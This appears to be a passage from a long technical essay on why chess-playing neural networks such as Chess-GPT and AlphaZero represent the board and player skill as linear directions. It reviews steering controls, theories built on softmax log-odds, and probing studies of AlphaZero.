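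Random vectors would be a weak control on their own. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 0.04, so a random vector mostly tests whether the network is sensitive to the size of a change in its activations. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why a placebo with some chess content is also needed. In that study's chess transformer, the direction for a broader concept (a king lined up with a long-range piece) changed the network's evaluations more than the pin direction did, even though the two had the same magnitude and were nearly perpendicular. The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its evaluation did. Counting wins avoids this second problem, since a network can't win more games without changing its moves.

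A control for the skill vector could contrast games that White won with games that White lost, using players of the same rating. HaileyStormC tried something similar with the Mamba model, subtracting the average activations in lost games from those in won games. The results were mixed, with slight improvements in some conditions. This suggests that a general "winning" vector doesn't produce Karvonen's gains, but the evidence is weak because the architecture and training data were different. Such a vector may also represent being ahead on the board, which doesn't help a player choose good moves.

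We would probably learn more from comparing the network's predictions with human moves than from any further match against Stockfish. If the vector represents skill, steering up should improve predictions of strong players' moves and worsen predictions of weak players' moves, and steering down should do the opposite. If steering instead damaged or improved the network in general, both sets of predictions would get worse or better together. This test needs only rated human games and the probabilities Chess-GPT assigns to each move, but Karvonen measured only wins.

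### Whether the unsteered network uses the direction

The gain after a random start shows that the later layers respond to the skill vector in a way that improves play. It doesn't show that the unsteered network chooses weaker moves because its activations are low along this direction. Steering may push the activations several times further than real games do, and the network could respond to a large push but not to the smaller differences between real games.

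A more direct test would change only the amount of the skill direction already present. If $\hat v$ is the skill vector scaled to length one, and $c$ is the average of $\hat v \cdot x$ in normal games, the edit is

$$x' = x - (\hat v \cdot x - c)\,\hat v .$$

This edit sets the network's value along the skill direction to $c$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If a low skill estimate causes the weak play after random openings, the edit should restore about as many wins as steering up does. In normal human games, it should make the network's predictions slightly worse, especially late in the game, when the moves contain more evidence about the players. Karvonen's vector projection may have been similar, but he gives no figures for it. A negative result wouldn't be decisive, because the network could represent skill along more than one direction, and this edit removes only one.

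## Whether softmax log-odds explain directions that no token names

Chess-GPT has a usable direction for player skill and one for each piece on each square, but its training does not require them. A network could make the same predictions while storing the board and the skill estimate in a form that no linear probe can read.

One explanation for linear representations starts from the softmax output layer, where the log-odds between two tokens are a linear function of the final residual-stream vector. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that training then makes the model represent the concepts behind the tokens linearly too. They developed the argument for ordinary text, where many tokens are meaningful words. It is harder to apply to Chess-GPT, because no character stands for "strong player" or "black bishop on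 g4".

### Concepts behind the tokens

Jiang and colleagues assume that yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal and whether they are male, underlie every text. A list $c$ of $m$ zeros and ones gives the values of the $m$ concepts, which may depend on one another.

Jiang and colleagues assume that no two lists of concept values share a token, so the next token determines the whole list. For example, "king" stands for royal and male, and "queen" for royal and not male. They make this assumption for simplicity, because it guarantees that every concept has pairs of tokens that differ in that concept alone.

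The text so far usually reveals only some of the concepts on the list. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the person is royal but not their gender. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the unknown concepts from the known ones.

A context $d$ has a vector $f(d)$, and the token for list $c$ has a vector $g(c)$. The token's logit is the inner product $f(d)\cdot g(c)$. In Chess-GPT, $f(d)$ is the final residual-stream vector and the $g(c)$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix.

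The assumption about tokens can't hold literally for Chess-GPT. Its 32 characters can correspond to at most 32 combinations of yes-or-no concept values, which is enough for five independent concepts. Describing a single square with 13 classes already takes four of those five.

### Why constant log-odds make differences parallel

Suppose that the odds of male against female are the same in every context $x$ that leaves gender open, whether the model compares "king" with "queen" or "man" with "woman". (This has to hold even for "man" and "woman" after a text about a ruler, where both words are very unlikely.) Write $\kappa$ for the logarithm of these odds. The softmax then gives

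$$(g_{\text{king}} - g_{\text{queen}})\cdot f(x) = \kappa = (g_{\text{man}} - g_{\text{woman}})\cdot f(x),$$

and subtracting one side from the other gives

$$\big[(g_{\text{king}} - g_{\text{queen}}) - (g_{\text{man}} - g_{\text{woman}})\big]\cdot f(x) = 0 .$$

The vector in square brackets is therefore perpendicular to every context vector that leaves gender open, and so to the whole space that these vectors span. The two differences are equal within that space, so they are parallel there. This is Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues, and the same steps work for any other pair of tokens that differ only in gender.

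The theorem leaves out directions that only contexts like "She is the" contribute, because these contexts settle the gender and make some probabilities zero, and zero has no logarithm. If men and women are equally common, $\kappa$ is zero and both differences are zero within the space, so the theorem is uninformative. It also concerns the token vectors $g$, while the chess probes use the context vectors $f$.

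The condition on the odds holds when the concepts are independent. When a concept depends directly on $k$ others, a more general theorem in the same paper shows only that the differences lie in a space of at most $2^k$ dimensions. When $k$ is nine, the limit is 512, the full width of Chess-GPT's residual stream. For skill, $k$ is probably far larger than nine, since skill affects which pieces are still on the board, where they stand and who is ahead.

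### The pull of gradient descent

Jiang and colleagues consider matching odds in every context too strict a requirement, so they give a second explanation for linearity, based on contexts that determine the concept's value. After a text about a man, for example, "queen" should have zero probability relative to "king". A softmax can't output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the two logits further apart.

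Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the vectors of two contexts, one that settles the concept as true and one that settles it as false. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two token vectors, such as $g_{\text{king}} - g_{\text{queen}}$. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem and simplify its loss to

$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}.$$

With the context vectors fixed, a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ replaces $\Delta$ with

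$$\Delta + \eta\left(e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1} f_1 - e^{\Delta\cdot f_0} f_0\right).$$

Each step adds some of $f_1$ and subtracts some of $f_0$ for every pair of tokens that differ in this concept. The loss approaches zero only if $\Delta$ grows without limit, so the random starting value matters less and less. An earlier result on gradient descent shows that $\Delta$ settles into the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on $f_1$ and $f_0$, so the man–woman difference becomes parallel to the king–queen difference (Theorem 4).

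In Theorem 5, training also updates the context vectors. If all the vectors start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, the difference $f_1 - f_0$ comes to point the same way as the token differences. This is the step that matters for probes, because it produces a direction in the activations.

Both theorems rely on probabilities that go to zero. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows why this assumption matters in a model where only the unembedding is trained. If two tokens both follow a context in the training data, gradient descent brings the difference between their logits to a finite value, their log-odds. Only tokens that never follow the context make the weights grow without limit towards a maximum-margin direction.

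Illegal moves are tokens of this kind, so gradient descent might help make some facts about the board linear. Skill is different because players at every level sometimes blunder and sometimes find excellent moves, so hardly any move is possible at one level and impossible at another.

This distinction is less clear in real training data. Most long contexts in chess games occur only once, so only one character ever follows them, and a network that fitted the data perfectly would assign every other character zero probability. Chess-GPT can't fit its data perfectly, because even its larger version was trained on about 130 characters per parameter, so it has to treat similar contexts alike.

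Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with three to seven concepts, using models that consisted only of tables of vectors. Vector differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. With 12 concepts and many of the possible combinations left out, the similarity was still 0.90 for the token vectors but fell to 0.55 for the context vectors. They suggest that insufficient training or the extra zero probabilities caused the drop. The drop matters for chess because human games cover a tiny part of all possible positions, and probes read the context vectors.

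They also found some of the predicted alignment in the large language model LLaMA-2. The average difference between the model's representations of French and Spanish versions of the same texts pointed more towards related token differences than unrelated ones. But a French word shows that the text is French, so this tests a concept that tokens name.

### Named, contrasted and diffuse concepts

A concept can affect a model's output in at least three ways, and the theory doesn't cover them equally well.

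A concept is *named* if the next token determines its value. For example, the token "queen" determines gender, and an "N" after a move number determines that White is moving a knight. Jiang and colleagues assume that every concept is named.

For a *contrasted* concept, no single token shows whether the concept holds, but the log-odds between one fixed pair of tokens rise whenever the concept becomes more likely. For example, a reviewer who loved a film may still call its villain terrible, but "great" generally becomes more likely relative to "terrible" as the review becomes more favourable. The difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows is therefore already a rough linear probe for the concept at the last layer.

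A *diffuse* concept also changes the probabilities, but which tokens become more likely depends on the rest of the context, so no fixed pair of tokens tracks it. Player skill is diffuse because strong players are more likely than weak ones to capture in some positions and less likely in others, and the character "x" marks the capture in both cases.

The board lies somewhere between these cases. A model like the one Davis and colleagues trained reads UCI moves one square at a time. Before White's first move, the next token can be g1, because the knight there can move, but not a1, because the rook there is blocked. White's eight pawns and two knights can all move, so the probabilities of the origin squares reveal where ten of the 32 pieces stand. They don't reveal where White's other six pieces or any of Black's are. Nor do they show what type of piece is on g1, since the type affects only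 the destination, one token later.

Even the mobile pieces show up less clearly in human games than in random ones. A legal move that nobody would play can be about as unlikely as an illegal one.

Blocked pieces and the opponent's pieces are mostly diffuse. For example, a black bishop on g4 can make White less likely to move the knight on f3 if the white queen is behind the knight, but it makes little difference if the queen has moved away.

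If the output were the main reason the board is represented linearly, probes should find the mover's pieces much more easily than the opponent's. The F1 scores showed only a tiny difference in Chess-GPT. Its output also gives even less information about the board than a UCI model's, because only 14 characters can legally follow the full stop where Karvonen reads the board: the letters for the five pieces other than the pawn, the "O" of castling, and the eight files on which a pawn move can start or end. Comparing mobile and blocked pieces of the same colour would be a closer test, but Karvonen doesn't report that comparison.

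### Why skill fails the log-odds condition

In the earlier example, strong players find the good move 60% of the time and weak players find it 30% of the time. If the player is strong with probability $q$, the network should give the move a probability of $0.3 + 0.3q$. In another position, 5% of strong players and 40% of weak ones play a tempting but bad move, so its probability should be $0.4 - 0.35q$. The table gives the log-odds of each move against all the alternatives.

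| Chance that the player is strong | Log-odds of strong against weak | Log-odds of the good move | Log-odds of the tempting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −0.83 | −0.42 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.20 | −1.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | −1.99 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.39 | −2.87 |

The log-odds of skill have no upper or lower limit, but the log-odds of the good move stay between −0.85 and 0.41 however certain the network becomes, so the second can't be a linear function of the first. The effect also has the opposite sign in the position with the tempting move.

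Skill therefore does not meet the condition of Theorem 3, which requires pairs of tokens that differ only in the concept and have constant log-odds. It does not meet the condition of Theorem 4 either, because none of these probabilities goes to zero.

A fixed direction at the last layer cannot make "x" more likely in one position and less likely in another. To produce this change of sign, the earlier layers have to combine the skill estimate with the position before the vector reaches the unembedding. Yet Karvonen's skill probe was most accurate at the last layer. It may read an estimate left over from earlier layers, which the unembedding does not need. Or it may pick up a small part of skill's effect that is the same in all positions, which would be a contrasted concept rather than skill as a whole.

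### Counting dimensions

The next objection is new here and doesn't come from any of these papers. A softmax responds only to differences between logits, and with 32 characters all the differences follow from 31 of them, for instance each character's logit minus that of the space. Chess-GPT's predictions therefore depend on at most 31 directions in a 512-dimensional stream. Changing the final vector along any of the other 481 dimensions leaves the log-odds as they were. (The final rescaling lets such a change stretch or shrink the log-odds together, but nothing more.)

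The board has 64 squares with 13 classes each, so each square needs 12 independent contrasts, for a total of 768. If linear structure comes from matching log-odds, this can account for only 31 dimensions, and something else must explain why the rest of the board is represented linearly.

This is suggestive, but it isn't a proof, because linear probes can read more facts than there are dimensions. Consider only whether each square is occupied. In a 31-dimensional space, 64 linear cut-offs can separate up to

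$$\sum_{i=0}^{31}\binom{64}{i}$$

patterns of occupied and empty squares, or about 45% of the $2^{64}$ that exist. Human games reach a minute fraction of these patterns, so 31 dimensions could be enough in principle, although a probe would have little room for error. The count also considers only the next character, and an activation can influence later characters too.

The last-layer results for Chess-GPT and for Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model strengthen the objection. They suggest that a good linear representation of the board exists outside the directions that the softmax uses, and matching log-odds can't explain that representation.

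Several theorems on when a network's outputs determine its internal representation also suggest that softmax log-odds alone don't explain why the board is stored linearly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that two networks with identical logits have final vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the final matrix has as many independent rows as the vectors have dimensions. Chess-GPT's vectors have 512 dimensions, but its matrix has at most 32 independent rows. Two networks of this shape could agree on every prediction while only one of them stored the board linearly.

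For networks trained to classify, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) guarantees a linear form only for the part of the hidden variables that affects the classification. In an extreme case, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) arranges the hidden vectors of a two-layer linear network in the shape of an elephant without changing the function the network computes.

### What a defender can reply

A defender could point out that Jiang and colleagues assumed named concepts only for convenience. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption. They note that a speaker's intent or tone can shape a sentence without ever appearing in it, which comes close to the case of player skill. Their model predicts the next token as an average over hidden concepts, weighted by how likely each combination is, just as a chess model should average over skill levels. They prove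 that under certain conditions the final vector is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where the square brackets hold one entry for every combination $c_i$ of concept values. If this were true of Chess-GPT, a linear probe might well be able to read the log-odds of skill at the last layer.

Chess-GPT doesn't meet the proof's conditions, though. The proof needs one more token than the final vector has dimensions, so Chess-GPT would need 513 tokens, but it has 32. At best, the result would cover the 31-dimensional part of the vector that affects the output.

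The context and the next token together must also leave almost no doubt about the hidden concepts. One term then dominates the average, so the logarithm of the sum is close to the logarithm of that term, which makes the relation linear. But one move leaves plenty of doubt about skill. If a player is equally likely to be strong or weak and then plays the good move in the table, the chance that the player is weak is still one in three.

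A third condition is that single tokens barely change the probabilities of the concepts. Player skill probably meets this condition. But the matrix $A$ is built from these same small changes, so it is unclear how much of such a concept $A$ would capture.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, linear classifiers identified the hidden concepts more accurately when the model had more observed variables from which to infer them. Their tests on real language models used 27 word-level contrasts, like the one between "king" and "queen". They didn't test whether models represent intent or tone linearly.

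*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) offers a more general defence. It argues that a trained network can undo the process that generated its data, up to a linear map, so that the true hidden variables become directions whether or not anyone has named them. However, the guarantee in *Complete or Sparse* assumes that the variables enter the logits linearly. Skill doesn't, because it changes the logits only in combination with the position. Such a theorem could show that a variable like "strong player with a good knight move available" is represented linearly, but this wouldn't imply a separate direction for skill.

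Chess-GPT has no softmax over whole continuations of a game. It predicts them one character at a time, each from a different vector, so the theorems, which are about a single inner product, don't cover the rest of the game as one output. Treating it as one output would bring skill much closer to being a named concept, because thirty more moves reveal a lot about a player's strength.

The softmax account also has trouble explaining which layers have the clearest linear representations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem that the formal results apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Chess-GPT makes this mismatch look worse. Its tokens partly reveal the board, which is easiest to read well before the last layer, but never reveal skill, which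 is easiest to read at the last layer. If the output layer were responsible for the linear form, it would be more natural for the board to be easiest to read in a later layer than skill.

### Other reasons for linear directions

Nanda and colleagues suggested a different explanation for the linear directions in Othello-GPT, which is that later layers can easily use them because every attention head and neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

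This would also let skill have different effects in different positions. Let $t$ be 1 when the position contains a tempting weak move and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for a strong player and 0 for a weak one. A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; t - s)$$

outputs 1 only when a weak player faces the temptation, and the next layers can use that output to raise the probability of the weak move. The neuron needs $t$ and $s$ as linear directions. It doesn't need a character that stands for either.

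Networks may tend to store information in forms that make it easy to retrieve, but this can't be a strict rule. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes the idea as largely speculative and lists concepts that networks store in other shapes. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Predictions at later characters also use information computed at earlier ones. Attention builds a later vector from linear maps of earlier vectors, and training adjusts the earlier vectors to reduce errors in the later predictions. The activation at a full stop in turn 10 therefore contributes to many predictions besides the next one. A bishop that is blocked now may move five turns later, so keeping track of it can improve later predictions. This can explain why the middle layers represent pieces that the next token doesn't reveal, but not why the board would be represented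 after the last layer. Only the unembedding uses that final vector, so any board representation there is probably left over from earlier layers.

For skill there is a more specific reason. By Bayes' rule, evidence about a hidden variable adds up in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}{P(\text{weak}\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})} + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(m_t\mid \text{strong}, m_{<t})}{P(m_t\mid \text{weak}, m_{<t})}$$

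Here $m_t$ is the player's move at turn $t$ and $m_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the earlier example of a blunder followed by a good move, the blunder contributes $\ln(0.02/0.08)$, or −1.39, and the good move contributes +0.69. Starting from even odds, the total log-odds are −0.69, which corresponds to the same one-in-three chance as before.

The residual stream works by adding vectors. If the network writes each move's contribution along the same direction, attention can combine the contributions from the whole game into a linear skill estimate. Attention takes averages rather than sums, so the network would also need a rough estimate of how many moves it has combined. The early layers would still have to evaluate each move in its position, which is a nonlinear calculation.

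If this explanation is right, the network's value along the skill direction should be a linear function of the log-odds of skill, as in the theorem by Liu and colleagues. Researchers could test this, but the belief-state studies instead recovered the probabilities themselves with a linear regression. Log-odds and probabilities are hard to tell apart when the estimate is uncertain, because their relationship is almost linear between about 20% and 80%. They differ clearly only when the estimate is nearly certain, and the moves of a single game probably don't often give that much evidence.

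None of these explanations needs a softmax, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show that parallel concept directions can arise without one. They trained networks with squared error on data with two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour, and solved the simplest case exactly. They then measured the cosine similarity between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones. In a two-layer linear network it ends at

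$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how much the effect of shape on the inputs depends on colour, relative to shape's effect regardless of colour, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. For example, if $\nu_x = 0.81$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the similarity is 0.10 in the raw inputs and 0.92 in the targets, and the network ends at a similarity of 0.69. Adding layers brings the directions closer to parallel.

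The formula also suggests why the prediction target is an unlikely source of the skill direction. Skill can take the place of shape in the formula, and two kinds of position can take the place of colour. If skill makes a character more likely in one kind of position and equally less likely in the other, its overall effect cancels and $\nu_y$ grows without limit. The similarity then approaches −1, so the skill directions for the two kinds of position become opposite. Real positions are less extreme, and Chess-GPT is neither linear nor trained with squared error. But if this reasoning carries over, a skill direction that works across positions probably comes from how the network gathers and stores its estimate of skill. The need to pass information through linear maps doesn't depend on tokens, so it should also favour linear directions in chess networks that take in a board and output moves.

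## Concept probes in AlphaZero and other networks that are given the board

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Like a language model, it produces its output through a softmax, but it receives the position directly and doesn't have to reconstruct it from a game record. AlphaZero should have some linear directions whether they come from the softmax or from the need to pass information through linear maps. Finding them therefore doesn't decide between the two explanations, but it helps to know which concepts are linear and at what depth.

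### What AlphaZero receives and predicts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied the network without the search.

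AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids called planes. One plane has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a knight and a 0 everywhere else. Another marks the opponent's knights, and each of the other five piece types has the same pair of planes. The input includes a set of these planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it. With further planes for repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and two move counters, there are 119 in all. The board is always shown from the side of the player to move, so AlphaZero's input already contains the mine/yours labels that Othello-GPT had to compute from the moves.

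The planes then pass through 20 residual blocks. Each block outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations for the whole board, which is 32 times the width of Chess-GPT's residual stream. From the second block on, block $\ell$ computes

$$x^{(\ell)} = \text{ReLU}\big(x^{(\ell-1)} + g_\ell(x^{(\ell-1)})\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function $g_\ell$ contains two convolutions, which combine the numbers for each square with those for the squares around it. Information from distant squares therefore takes several blocks to arrive.

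The output has 73 kinds of move for each of the 64 squares where a move could start: 56 along ranks, files and diagonals, 8 knight moves, and 9 promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. That makes 4,672 moves, of which only a few dozen are legal in a typical position.

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move of its games against itself. The search returns a probability $\pi_a$ for each move $a$, and the network learns to match it with its own probability $p_a$. The loss is

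$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + \text{value and regularisation terms}.$$

Chess-GPT's loss has the same form as the first term, except that its target assigns probability 1 to the actual next character. AlphaZero's targets come from search, and it isn't trained on human games.

### From the last block to the move probabilities

In a softmax, the log-odds of two moves equal the difference of their logits. In Chess-GPT, that difference is linear in the final residual-stream vector. AlphaZero has a nonlinear step between its last block and the logits. According to the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the block's output goes through a 1×1 convolution with a ReLU, then a second 1×1 convolution, then the softmax.

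A 1×1 convolution applies the same matrix at every square without mixing the squares. Let $x_s$ be the 256 numbers for square $s$ after the last block. Leaving out any rescaling, the logit for move type $k$ from square $s$ is

$$h_s = \text{ReLU}(A x_s + a), \qquad z_{s,k} = w_k \cdot h_s + b_k .$$

The log-odds between two moves are therefore linear in $h$ but not in $x$, and McGrath and colleagues probed $x$. Unlike in Chess-GPT's last layer, the effect of adding a fixed vector to $x$ depends on the position, because the ReLU may block part of the change.

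AlphaZero also lacks the hidden concepts that the theorems on log-odds assume. Every concept that McGrath and colleagues probed is a function of the position, so AlphaZero's input already determines its value. The network may need many layers to work out whether a player can capture a queen, but the answer is not uncertain. The argument from gradient descent fits a little better. The search never tries an illegal move, so its target probability is exactly zero, and training keeps pushing its logit down. This might help explain linear directions for whatever makes moves illegal, but not for king safety.

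The number of dimensions is less of a problem for the softmax explanation in AlphaZero than in Chess-GPT. AlphaZero's 4,672 logits give 4,671 independent log-odds, compared with 31 in Chess-GPT, and McGrath and colleagues probed only about 200 concepts.

The value output complicates the comparison further. It comes from another 1×1 convolution with a ReLU, followed by a linear layer and a tanh. If $y$ is the number that enters the tanh, the value is $v = \tanh y$. Converting $v$ to an expected score between 0 and 1 gives $E = (1+v)/2$, and then

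$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E} = 2y .$$

The value output also has a log-odds form, although it isn't a softmax over moves. In language-model terms, "this position is good for the player to move" is a named concept in AlphaZero. Many chess concepts are reasons a position is good or bad, so they may be linear because of the value output.

### Fitting the concept probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that Karvonen used as an opponent. These include material, mobility, king safety and threats, with separate scores for each side and phase of the game. They concentrated on the difference between the two sides, adjusted for the phase. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins, open files and features of the pawn structure.

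The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, with duplicates removed. For each concept with a continuous score, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes on 100,000 positions and used separate sets of 30,000 for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. Rare concepts therefore had fewer training examples, with a minimum of 50,363.

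They fitted a separate probe for each concept, at each block, at many points in AlphaZero's training. For a continuous concept with value $c_n$ in position $n$, a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w\cdot x_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda |b| .$$

The term $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero, which limits overfitting but also makes it hard for the probe to read information spread over many activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe first passes its output through a sigmoid to turn it into a probability.

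The score for continuous concepts is $r^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains. At $r^2 = 0.75$ the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.75} = 0.5$. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe, so a score of 0.8 means 90% correct.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" compares its concept probes' scores with those of probes fitted to the raw input, probes fitted to an untrained network, and probes trained to predict random numbers instead of the concept. The random targets gave scores of zero everywhere. The raw input is a particularly important baseline for AlphaZero because it contains the whole position. A probe at block 10 is evidence about the network's computation only if it does better than one fitted to the raw input.

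### What becomes readable, and when

The probes predicted Stockfish's total score well. After ten blocks, $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 of the million training steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

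AlphaZero's opening play changed in the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. The timing suggests that the concepts and the better moves developed together, but many things change at once when a network improves quickly.

In the trained network, most concepts became more readable over the first blocks, then changed little from block 10 onwards. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks choose between moves or compute things outside the list of concepts tested. The gradual rise fits how convolutions work, since each one combines information only from nearby squares. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into simpler parts without using concept labels, one part of the first layer showed diagonal moves of three squares or fewer, and longer moves appeared only in later layers.

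An explanation based on the output doesn't easily account for these concepts being linear at block 10. Ten more nonlinear blocks and a nonlinear output head separate that block from the move probabilities, so linear log-odds at the output can't directly make a concept linear there. Training might favour a linear form in earlier blocks because later blocks preserve it, but that is closer to the explanation based on passing information between layers.

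One concept, whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn, kept getting easier for probes to detect throughout the network. No single move in the policy output corresponds to this threat, because the right defence may be a king move in one position and a capture in another. But the threat affects the value output directly, since leaving it unanswered loses the game.

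The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also suggest that the probe was detecting AlphaZero's own assessment of the position, which differs from Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.05% of these errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 positions, the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture in advance.

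McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts themselves. When they used only differences in piece counts, the fitted weights settled near the pieces' traditional values after 128,000 training steps. When they included broader concepts, material already mattered at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000. These regressions don't use the network's activations, so they show which concepts the value tracks but not how the network calculates it.

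### Concepts that fade or never appear

In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance peaked in early blocks and fell sharply in later ones. (Imbalance compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight.) The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may keep it in a nonlinear form. Stockfish's definitions may also fit AlphaZero less well as its own assessment develops. According to the journal version, the match with Stockfish's threats first improved and then declined as AlphaZero grew stronger.

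Probes for the board state in Chess-GPT also work best before the last layer. The decline is steeper in AlphaZero, but the sparse probes could exaggerate it. If the network spread the same information over more activations, the penalty on the weights would lower a sparse probe's score even if an ordinary linear probe could still recover all of it.

The difference in material shows how much the penalty matters. If a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, the difference between the two sides is an exact weighted sum of the input planes, so an ordinary linear probe could read it perfectly from the raw input. Yet McGrath and colleagues found that their sparse probe could predict it only after the network was trained, and that the score rose with depth. They conclude that the probe can use only a limited part of the activations, and that later layers encode the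 difference compactly. So for this concept, a rising score shows that the network gathers information that was already linearly readable into fewer activations.

Pawn concepts were disproportionately hard to read, and a few concepts scored near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty again, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. But some of these concepts also need more computation. One is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's only bishop. Let $l$ be 1 if the bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let $P_l$ and $P_d$ be the numbers of that player's pawns on light and dark squares. The concept is then

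$$l\,P_l + (1-l)\,P_d .$$

Computing this number requires multiplying the bishop's square colour by the pawn counts. A linear probe can't do that, just as it couldn't recover disc colours in Othello from ownership and turn. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether AlphaZero computes the number in a form the probe can't read or doesn't compute it at all, perhaps because it doesn't need it.

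### Why the piece positions and player skill are missing

Neither of Chess-GPT's two main results has a counterpart in this study. AlphaZero's input already contains the piece positions, with one number for each type of piece on each square, so a probe on the input for "my knight on f3" needs a single weight of 1. Finding the board in AlphaZero's activations would show only that the network had kept its input.

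AlphaZero does appear to keep some of the board input through its layers. McGrath and colleagues followed one activation at the e4 square that responds to opposing pawns in the centre, and found nearly the same response in all 20 layers. They point out that the network needs the piece positions to assign probability to legal moves. Chess-GPT also needs the positions for this, but has to compute them first.

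Skill is missing because estimating it would help AlphaZero little in training. AlphaZero plays both sides of its training games, and the training buffer holds only the latest million positions. It makes some weak moves because it adds noise to its move probabilities and samples its early moves at random, but a weak move made by chance doesn't predict another one later. The policy target is the search's recommendation for the current position, so it wouldn't change if one player were weaker.

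McGrath and colleagues' definition of a concept also excludes skill, because a player's rating isn't a function of the position. But their test positions came from games between people, and ChessBase records many of the players' ratings, so researchers could use those ratings to fit a skill probe to AlphaZero's activations. Like a skill probe on Karvonen's Stockfish-trained model, this probe would be a useful control for Chess-GPT, although any comparison would have to account for AlphaZero's much wider activations.

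### From correlation to causal tests

Both versions of the AlphaZero study claim only correlation between human concepts and the network's activations. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the same accompanying feature can be present in those positions too.

McGrath and colleagues considered interventions but saw two obstacles. Chess concepts are entangled, so changing the position to make a queen impossible to capture may also expose the king to check. Changing the activations directly instead, as Karvonen later did, may push the network into a state that never occurs in real games and make its later computations meaningless.

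Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own choices instead of human labels. They took a line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it had also explored. Let $x_t^+$ and $x_t^-$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines. They then looked for the vector $v$ that solves

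$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot x_t^+ \ge v\cdot x_t^- \quad\text{for all } t \le T .$$

In practice the inequality needs a positive margin, because otherwise $v = 0$ would satisfy it. Finding $v$ is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. If the better line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off later, to make $v$ less likely to mix several concepts.

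The method resembles contrastive activations, except that it requires the right order at every step instead of comparing averages. Finding such a $v$ is weak evidence by itself, because in a space of 16,384 dimensions a suitable vector always exists for up to 16,384 linearly independent differences, whatever they represent. The method also assumes that concepts are linear, so it can't test whether they are.

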